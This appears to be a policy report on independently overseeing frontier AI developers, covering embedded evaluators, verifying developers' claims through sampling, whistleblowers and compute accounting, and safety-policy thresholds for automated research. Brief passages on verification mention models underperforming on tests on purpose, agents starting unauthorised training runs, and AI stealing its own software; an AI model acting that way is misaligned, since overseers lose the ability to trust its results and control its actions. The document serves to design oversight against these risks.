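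Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand, owner of the firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the access as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard.

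Krell is right about the scale. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on a single internal platform, or 5,000 for each METR employee. The team can't review everything, but it can choose what to look at without asking the company first, which is much better than reading a selection the company made. Krell's point about rotation also applies to small teams, because people who share an office with researchers for years may come to see things the way the researchers do.

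### Who pays, who chooses and who can leave

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for assessments. Companies do give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. This is much better than charging a fee as an auditor does, but METR still depends on companies for access it can't easily get elsewhere. Only Anthropic, for example, can provide an unreleased Anthropic model. An assessor can therefore fear losing access even if it takes no money from a developer. METR has said that in its four-company pilot, it was reluctant to contest redactions partly because it wanted to preserve good relations.

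METR has another tie to the industry. *Featured Research* says that METR has advised developers on their safety policies, so when it later assesses whether a company has reached a threshold in such a policy, it may be judging rules it helped to shape. This is understandable, since few organisations know enough to do either job, but it is one more reason to have several assessors.

A developer still picks its own assessors, which worries some of the experts Reuters spoke to. A company can benefit from this even if it picks a good assessor, by choosing one whose main interest lies elsewhere or by inviting a strict one to examine the company's strongest area. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is made up of outsiders and appoints some of the company's directors, could make the choice less one-sided. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust may request an external review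 of Anthropic's risk reports, but it didn't request one for the August report.

Outside assessors' publication rights have improved. METR's early tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic were informal, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments at the time. By spring 2026, METR was thanking the companies in its pilot for more editorial independence than in any earlier evaluation, and its embedded team can now publish without approval. Assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's tiers, such as SecureBio, still need the company's agreement to make a finding public.

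A company's right to withdraw could undo much of this. In the pilot, a company could leave without METR announcing it. The public accounts of the embedded arrangement don't explain how either side may end it. Because Anthropic announced the placement so prominently, the public would at least notice if it stopped. But Anthropic could reduce the team's access gradually, which would be harder for outsiders to see. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its reports, so readers could compare one report with the next. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who come from a regulator with legal powers.

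### The case for confidentiality

Developers also have security reasons for confidentiality, and METR's experience supports them. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its computer systems methodically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is attractive to attackers, and each additional assessor gives them another target.

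Privacy matters too. METR's evidence included who had contributed to which advances and how much individual teams thought AI helped them. Publishing all of it would show competitors which people to hire. Employees might also be less honest in surveys and interviews if they expected their answers to be made public.

METR conceded in 2025 that transparency sometimes reduces security. It wanted developers to publish how they make decisions about scaling up, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers much better, but it didn't ask them to share everything about unreleased models. Whistleblowers don't have to publish a company's training methods to reveal that it isn't following its policy.

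Confidential reports to government, which Chan and colleagues propose for the most sensitive measures of automation, would go further. Officials could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and judge whether it supports the conclusions. They could also compare a company's public and private accounts, as METR did with the August report. In thezvi's view, Congress should want to see the full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The government would need systems that can protect the evidence and staff who can understand it. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, but the company wouldn't have chosen these additional reviewers.

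Industry-wide figures would give the public some information directly. Suppose four developers privately report research acceleration of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, and the government publishes only the average, 1.5. Each company can use its own figure to work out the average of the other three, but it can't tell which of them is ahead. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure.

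An overseer most needs to know when one company is moving twice as fast as the rest, and the average also hides this. The government could also publish the highest figure without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that people in the industry would probably guess which one it was.

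## Checking that a developer's account is complete and true

An official who reads a developer's full confidential report is still reading the company's own account of itself. Before relying on it, an overseer needs to check three claims:

- The developer declared every relevant model and project.
- It computed its figures the way it says it did.
- Neither the developer nor the model held the test results down.

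Suppose a developer reports that it has four unreleased models, that AI leads 26 per cent of its research, and that its best model fails a test of autonomous research. The developer might have a fifth model, or it might have left its most automated team out when calculating the 26 per cent. The best model might have passed the test if anyone had tried harder to get it to. Each statement could be false while the other two are true, so an overseer has to check them separately.

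### Why completeness is the hardest to check

An overseer can check a figure by requesting the records behind it and recalculating it. If a test score looks suspiciously low, the overseer can examine the model itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks. A model that already has a skill usually shows it after a little extra training, while a model that lacks the skill has to learn it. The group also suggests having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform.

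An overseer looking for an undeclared model has nothing to start from, so failing to find one proves very little, though finding one would disprove the developer's claim that its list is complete. In its work at Anthropic, METR depended on the company for its list of models and even for their names, though there's no sign that Anthropic left anything out. The Indian Express reports that METR knew the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3, Model 4 and "Unreleased 2022", and understood that Anthropic used other codenames internally. Anyone who came across an unfamiliar codename in a company document would have had to ask whether it belonged to a model on the list.

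The available methods differ in which of the three claims they can test.

| Method | Did the developer declare everything? | Are the figures right? | Are the test results too low? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling work records | No, it covers only listed records | Yes, within a margin of error | Sometimes, from training records |
| Repeat ratings | No | Yes, where a figure rests on judgement | No |
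| Interviews | Gives leads | Gives leads | Gives leads |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if someone knows and speaks | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reconciling compute | Finds large gaps in known data centres | Yes, for compute figures | No |
| Attestation | Only on chips equipped for it | Yes, for calculations | Can confirm which model the testers had |

### Sampling and repeat ratings

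An auditor who can't read every record can draw some at random. Suppose a developer lists its research tasks with an automation level for each, and 1 per cent of the levels are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 300 tasks contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If the auditor checks 300 tasks and finds no error, the error rate on the list is probably below 1 per cent. A sample of this size could also test Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent at AL4. The standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 300), or about 0.025, so the sample would usually come within five percentage points of the true share. That is precise enough to distinguish 26 per cent from 15 or 40 per cent, but not from 23 per cent.

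All this works only if the list is complete. Suppose it contains 10,000 correctly rated tasks, 2,600 of them at AL4, and the developer has left out another 500 AL4 tasks from a project that AI leads. Checking a sample, or even all 10,000 tasks, would find no errors. The list would put the share of tasks at AL4 at 26 per cent, but the true share is 3,100 out of 10,500, or about 30 per cent. The larger problem is that nobody outside the developer would know about the project.

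Random sampling is also much better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. If the one project that matters is among 2,000 on the list, a sample of 300 has a 15 per cent chance of including it. An auditor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where the risk is greatest, such as among the longest-running agents. The developer should hand over the list before it learns which records the auditor will pick, so that it can't alter those records first.

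OpenAI's agreement with METR, signed on 16 November 2026, allows this kind of sampling. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that METR may sample model snapshots, training and test outputs, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Even a good sample from this run can't show what happened in others.

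When a figure depends on judgement, the auditor can have someone else rate the same records. This matters for Anthropic's index, because Anthropic's own models did the rating. People could rate a sample again without seeing the models' ratings, and the auditor could count how often their ratings match the models'.

Raw agreement looks better than it is, though. Suppose 26 per cent of tasks are at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent lower, and treat the lower levels as one group. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree on

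0.26² + 0.64² + 0.10² ≈ 0.49

or about half of the tasks. If real raters agreed on 80 per cent, they would have covered only about 60 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Another company's model could rate far more records than people could, and it would have no reason to favour Claude's work. Anthropic would have to show its research to a rival's model, but the model could run on isolated computers at Anthropic's site and send out only ratings. AI Futures Project points out that one can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory, which makes AI useful for audits that must protect secrets. The rival may not want its model on those computers either, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would avoid that problem. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, such as overrating an agent that writes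 long logs. Using both people and another company's model is therefore safer than using either alone.

Using a rival to check a developer has a partial precedent. In August 2025, OpenAI described an exercise in which it and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, so neither company chose the tests used on its own models. But the exercise covered only publicly released models, and neither company rated the other's research records.

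An overseer can also compare a company's figures with outside measurements. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. This discrepancy doesn't mean that Anthropic miscalculated, since the two may use different tests and sets of models, but an auditor can use it to decide which calculation to ask about.

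### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about projects the developer has not declared. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 employees know about such a project. An assessor who interviews 15 employees at random has a 14 per cent chance of speaking to at least one of the 20. The assessor would do better to choose people whose jobs give them a view of the whole company, such as those who allocate chips to teams or approve large training runs.

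The person also has to feel free to answer. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators discussed having company employees observe embedded teams to protect trade secrets. But people will be more guarded in front of a colleague who answers to the same managers. The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but prevent any individual evaluator from comparing two companies' current practice.

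Employees' statements may also be hard to use. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors in OpenAI's November agreements, can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a fair basis, because employees can be wrong and may know only part of a story. But some facts about an undeclared project may exist only in people's memories, and the company then decides whether Apollo can publish them or only disclose the refusal.

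A whistleblower doesn't have to wait for an assessor to ask. Suppose again that 20 people know about a project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If each person's chance falls to 1 per cent, the total falls to 18 per cent. People don't decide independently, because a threat that silences one employee is likely to silence the others too. The method therefore depends partly on protection from retaliation, which Fist and colleagues want Congress to legislate.

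Recent events at OpenAI suggest how easily employees can be discouraged from talking to outside assessors. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. The public can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni's version will be less likely to talk to an assessor, even one the company invited in.

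Automation could weaken whistleblowing further. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may employ fewer researchers as AI takes over the work. If only five people know about a project and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report is 23 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when 20 people know. But they also point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Oversight may therefore have to rely less on whistleblowers and more on records, which makes it more important to know whether the records are complete.

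### Reconciling compute

Any large AI project uses chips, even if it is secret or mislabeled. An overseer can therefore work out how much computing a company's chips did and compare that with the amount its declared activities used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. If the declared activities account for nearly all the computing, too little is left for a large undeclared project.

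Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent of full speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

or about 1.0 × 10^26 in a 30-day month and 1.3 × 10^27 in a year. If the declared activities explain 97 per cent of this, the other 3 per cent comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a month and 3.8 × 10^25 in a year. The yearly figure is nearly four times the EU threshold.

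| Unexplained share | FLOP in a month | FLOP in a year | Time to reach the EU threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 19 months |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 months |
| 3% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 months |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1 month |

To rule out a hidden training run above the EU threshold within a year, the overseer would have to explain more than 99.2 per cent of the company's computing. Ordinary accounts that came this close to complete would be very good.

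The unexplained compute could run AI researchers instead of training a model. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. If the missing 3 per cent ran at the same 40 per cent of full speed, it could produce 1.5 million tokens per second, enough for 30,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. That would match the number on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even at 10 per cent of full speed the missing compute could run 7,500 agents, which would be a large research staff to leave out of a developer's account of how much of its research is automated.

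The difficult part is deciding what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that training and other AI work are hard to tell apart at the level of a chip because both consist of basic arithmetic. The auditor therefore tries to show that as much chip time as possible was not used for a violation. For example, there might be proof that some chips served customers, and others might have repeated a declared training run closely enough to confirm it. The remaining chip time has to be too little for a violation.

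Honest accounts also contain gaps, because developers often save memory during training by doing some calculations twice, and the formula 6ND leaves out the repeats. If a developer repeated the entire first pass through the model, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The formula would then miss a quarter of the chips' work, about eight times the 3 per cent in the example. Both sides have to agree in advance whether to count the operations a model needs, the operations the chips perform, or the hours the chips are busy.

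Limits on the connections between chips avoid some of this trouble. If a group of chips can exchange data only slowly with the rest, those chips can't take part in a larger training run, however poor the developer's records are. But these limits would do little to stop undeclared research by AI agents on the same chips, because running a copy of a model to answer questions or write code requires far fewer chips working together than training does.

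A power meter can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's accounts. A large training run repeats the same step many times, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with each repetition. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this pattern to look for training in data centres that had declared only inference. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method found at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. They used simulated data, so the result still needs to be confirmed at real sites. The method also wouldn't show whether an inference workload was answering customers or running the company's own research agents.

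### Why research monitoring needs compute records

Compute accounting is the only method here that can estimate the maximum amount of undeclared work without relying on a list from the company or an employee who speaks up. An overseer who wants to monitor research instead of setting compute thresholds will still need to know how many chips a company has and what it used them for. Otherwise, a claim such as "AI leads 26 per cent of our research" might cover only the research that the company chose to count.

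An undeclared project can be important and still barely change such percentages. Suppose half of a company's compute goes to research, and 6 per cent of that half goes to safety. If an unexplained 3 per cent of all compute turns out to be research too, safety's share of research falls only to about 5.7 per cent. An overseer who looked only at shares would see almost no error, but the unexplained compute could be a training run well above the EU threshold.

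Compute records can't reveal every small model or new method, so overseers still depend on people and documents to learn about these. Training a 14-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only 0.1 per cent of the example company's yearly total, which is too little for any realistic reconciliation to detect. A researcher can also have an important idea without using any chips.

The accounts also cover only the data centres the overseer knows about. A company could rent chips elsewhere, possibly abroad, so the auditor needs purchase records and cloud contracts as well as readings from the company's own buildings.

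### Attestation

Hardware or cryptography can make some of these records hard to falsify. In remote attestation, a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, records a digital fingerprint of the program it is running. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. An auditor can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the declared program. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hardware-backed evidence could give an overseer more confidence that reports came from the chips under supervision. Meters on the chips could also count activity, such as clock cycles, to help track how much compute is used.

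The same work discusses training transcripts, in which the developer saves snapshots of a model's weights during training. An auditor can take one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the following snapshot. Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and gives a false account of 100 of them. Repeating 30 at random would catch at least one false stretch about 96 per cent of the time, using 3 per cent of the original compute. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that would still be a large amount of compute, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

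*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) envisages "receipts" for inference, the running of a model after training. A receipt could confirm that testers had evaluated the model in use, or that an automated system was monitoring it. This would help expose a developer that gave testers a weaker model than its staff use, though it wouldn't show whether the model had performed as well as it could in the tests.

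Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let one party prove that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could prove to an auditor that it had correctly calculated its reported automation share from a fixed set of records, without showing the auditor any research. Neither the proof nor a chip's signature can confirm that the set included every project, or that a rating of AL3 was sensible.

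A developer's account is complete only if the receipts for all the work add up to the full capacity of all the chips. This is still compute accounting, but with more trustworthy entries. The equipment for doing this across a whole company isn't ready. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still recommending a government and industry consortium to develop prototypes, hardware test sites, and a first fully verifiable data centre.

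### Whether auditors and penalties are enough

AI Futures Project thinks that overseeing companies within one country doesn't require such equipment. It argues that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors with access like that of privileged employees, and expects embedded auditors backed by government enforcement to be enough for domestic rules. It doubts that a company would physically tamper with its own data centres to defeat even software-based checks, but a state could do much more to deceive another state.

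A determined government could require managers to testify under oath and demand invoices for chips, cloud services and electricity. An auditor could then check a company's reported compute against this evidence without special hardware.

Penalties depend on detection, however. A company that expects to gain $1 billion from an undeclared project will be deterred by a fine only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds $1 billion. The fine has to be about $1.6 billion with the 64 per cent chance of a report in the whistleblower example, and about $5.5 billion with an 18 per cent chance. The threat of prison might deter executives more than a fine would, but it also depends on detection.

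The auditors also need the access that AI Futures Project assumes. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has nearly that much, but OpenAI's November agreements provide far less. thezvi reports that the assessors have no access to Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo has six people there for four months, while Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In thezvi's view, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. These arrangements could become much better in time, but none is meant to look for undeclared projects.

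Evaluators' independence is another weak point. Anthropic named Faculty's owner, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor with such business may still point out a wrong figure, but it has more to lose by spending months looking for a project that the client says doesn't exist.

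AI Futures Project would have even independent auditors with full access check compute. One of its main proposals would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, with auditors verifying the split. Its disagreement with the supporters of attestation is mostly about whether people inside the company can read the compute records reliably enough without hardware support. They would have to read the records closely, because the two minimums leave only 5 per cent for making models more capable. If another 3 per cent went unexplained, a company could be doing 60 per cent more of that work than the rule allowed.

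## What a measurement should trigger

Even if auditors find that a company's research is moving twice as fast as before, the company may carry on. Monitoring restrains a developer only if someone has decided in advance which result should trigger a response, who declares that it has occurred, and what the developer must then do. So far developers have mostly decided these questions themselves, in voluntary safety policies.

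### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

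This is a stricter test than doubling the productivity of staff. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Earlier versions of the policy used the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 as the normal rate. The current version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. A past period of unusually fast progress therefore makes the threshold harder to meet.

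Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, and the policy doesn't require a pause if it has. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings for outside review. The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing a model, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It has made separate commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

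Anthropic's older policy was firmer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025 let the company deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That worry is reasonable, but because of it, meeting the threshold now triggers only a list of projects. Anthropic had already finished one of them when it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

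OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this lasts for several months. "High" calls for stronger security, and at "Critical" OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. An internal safety group advises, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's response is stricter than Anthropic's, but a company whose research had sped up threefold could pass Anthropic's threshold while still well short of OpenAI's "Critical".

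Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, with no numerical threshold, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. It mainly calls for better protection against theft. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's description of the danger, which is that misuse of such models leads to the spread of other powerful AI. Both companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed since 2025.

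### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold has already had its first real use. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces it through the company's filings before its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it published a system card saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

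As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Benchmark scores can confirm an acceleration only after the research behind them is over, so there's a good case for acting on forecasts. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them. It also removed forecasts, among other things, from METR's November report.

The observed figures were also very close to the limit. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Nobody can measure research acceleration to within 2 per cent, so the decision was bound to require judgement.

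Anthropic first said it was evaluating the implications, and on 30 November its chief executive announced some restraints. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues.

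Neither restraint appears among the policy's planned responses to the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

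### How often to measure

A threshold is also only as good as the timing of the measurements. Suppose the length of task that a model can do doubles every four months. After t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/4)

which is about 1.7 after three months and 8 after a year. The last column of the table adds 11 weeks for preparing the report, about as long as METR's study of Anthropic took.

| Time between reports | Growth between reports | Growth by the time the next report is ready |
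| --- | --- | --- |
| Two months | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 12-fold |

If a model could do 16-hour tasks at the time of one annual report, its successors would be doing 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks of work, when the next was due. A regulator who has to wait for the finished report would need to set the trigger well below the dangerous level to be sure of acting before models reach it. The trigger would have to be at about 38 per cent of that level with quarterly reports, and about 8 per cent with annual ones. A trigger that low would catch many models that nobody is worried about. Quick, rough measurements every few weeks are probably more useful here than a thorough annual study.

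Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) recommends measuring every two months. The paper considers AI dangerous once AI makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress means gains from better methods and data, without extra chips. To leave some margin, it recommends that the company pause at twofold acceleration unless it already has strong safeguards, such as protection against theft by states and outside approval of its most important decisions.

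Forethought would normally require three years' worth of progress within 18 months, to avoid reacting to a few lucky months. But such a long window delays the response. If the pace suddenly tripled, the company would work at that dangerous pace for nine months before the 18-month total reached three years' worth (9 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 36 months). When AI is very likely the cause, Forethought accepts a shorter window, a year's progress in six months, which would trigger a response after three months at that pace. For sudden jumps, it adds a direct test of whether a model can do research tasks alone.

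### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Frequent measurement doesn't make an estimate precise. Suppose the limit is twofold acceleration and the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 2.6. If this is a 95 per cent range, and errors by the same factor in either direction are equally likely, the middle is about 1.84 (√(1.3 × 2.6)) and the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 32 per cent. The company could pause for three months now or spend six months gathering better evidence.

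| True acceleration | If the company pauses now | If it waits six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | It gives up 3.9 months of progress at the old pace, for nothing | It loses nothing |
| 2.6 | It gains three months for safeguards and puts off 7.8 months of progress | It makes 15.6 months of progress without new safeguards, where the limit allowed 12 |

An unnecessary pause also reduces sales and lets rivals catch up. At these odds, pausing is still the better choice if missing a real crossing would be more than about twice as bad as pausing unnecessarily (0.68 / 0.32 ≈ 2.1). Someone who fears losing control of AI will easily think it is that bad, but someone who mainly fears a less careful rival taking the lead may not.

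A rule should therefore specify which part of the range counts. If the company must act as soon as the top of the range reaches 2, it acts when the central estimate is about 1.4. If it may wait until the bottom reaches 2, it acts when the central estimate is about 2.8. Where acceleration takes a year to double, the company would act a year later under the second rule, although both rules set the limit at 2.

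False alarms do less damage if the first measures are mild. A company might introduce a short wait for new models at an estimate of 1.4 and pause only at a higher one. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter consequences may be sensible, but doesn't set any.

### Minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues drew up safeguards that should be ready before automation goes too far. They based them on a two-day workshop whose 20 participants included researchers, policymakers and people from industry in several jurisdictions. Two safeguards are due by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering:

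- The developer's staff thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety.
- The developer can detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

By one definition, AI automates "most" research when a company would lose more by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies what staff produce by u, a company that gives it up loses a share 1 − 1/u of their output, which is more than half when u is above 2. The median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 poll put u at about 4. Even if that estimate was considerably too high, Anthropic may well have passed this threshold already.

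The other two safeguards should be in place before AI can rapidly improve itself, with little human help, to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, developers should quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from both internal and released models, and protect their software from theft by well-funded attackers or by the AI itself. Clymer and colleagues say this threshold may never be crossed, and propose no specific way to measure it.

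They also call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so nothing happens to a developer that passes one unprepared. They warn that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began on the day of publication would not be ready until spring 2027.

### Comprehension audits

An auditor can test whether staff understand their automated research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an examination much like a thesis defence. Auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

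The team has to explain the design, the code and the reasons for its decisions without help from AI. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can explain each important aspect. The team doesn't have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because no one in the field can.

If the team fails, the company can't release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. Smaller gaps lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must reverse the affected releases. Missing the meeting puts the work on hold, so the team gains nothing by postponing. Appeals go to a review board, but the restrictions remain while it decides. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, since people who fear for their jobs would try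 to bluff.

If agents produce work faster than people can understand it, releases slow to the speed at which people can follow, so no one has to decide how much acceleration is too much. A company that moves three times as fast and still understands its work could carry on.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random auditing is therefore good at detecting a general decline but could easily miss one badly understood component. They also propose that auditors pick some cases based on warning signs, such as unreviewed code.

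Their evidence of decline comes from public AI software projects run by 224 organisations. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate where the code showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent where it didn't. These figures cover somewhat different sets of code, but together they suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Conditions inside a frontier developer may differ, though Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying he barely looks at raw code anymore.

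No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature, that few outsiders are qualified, and that competition could push companies to weaken the standard. Staff can also fully understand a change and still misjudge whether it is safe.

### Sharing internal models with rivals

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer to offer a new model to researchers at other AI companies as soon as its own staff could use it. This would not depend on any measure of acceleration. Under this rule, its developer would have had to offer Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Rivals would learn what the model could do, and their safety teams could look for problems its developer had missed.

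The main purpose is to change incentives. Companies automate AI research partly because a better research model helps them build the next one before anyone else. If competitors can use the same model, its owner gains much less of an advantage, and companies may invest in something else.

In the short run, however, the rule would probably speed up the industry, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools. The commercial motive would also remain, since customers pay a lot for good coding models. A regulator would have to stop companies from offering rivals a weakened version or charging a prohibitive price. Wider access would also give thieves more places from which to steal a model whose risks nobody yet understands.

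### Limits on the use of compute

The AI Futures Project's options from August 2026 would slow research directly. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare data for later training and make models cheaper to run.

A more lasting option is the two minimums mentioned earlier, 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. These would leave a company 5 per cent for improving its models, a cut of nine-tenths if that work had previously used half of its compute. The group assumes that safety research would also produce capability insights worth about another 5 per cent of compute, so the effective cut would be closer to four-fifths.

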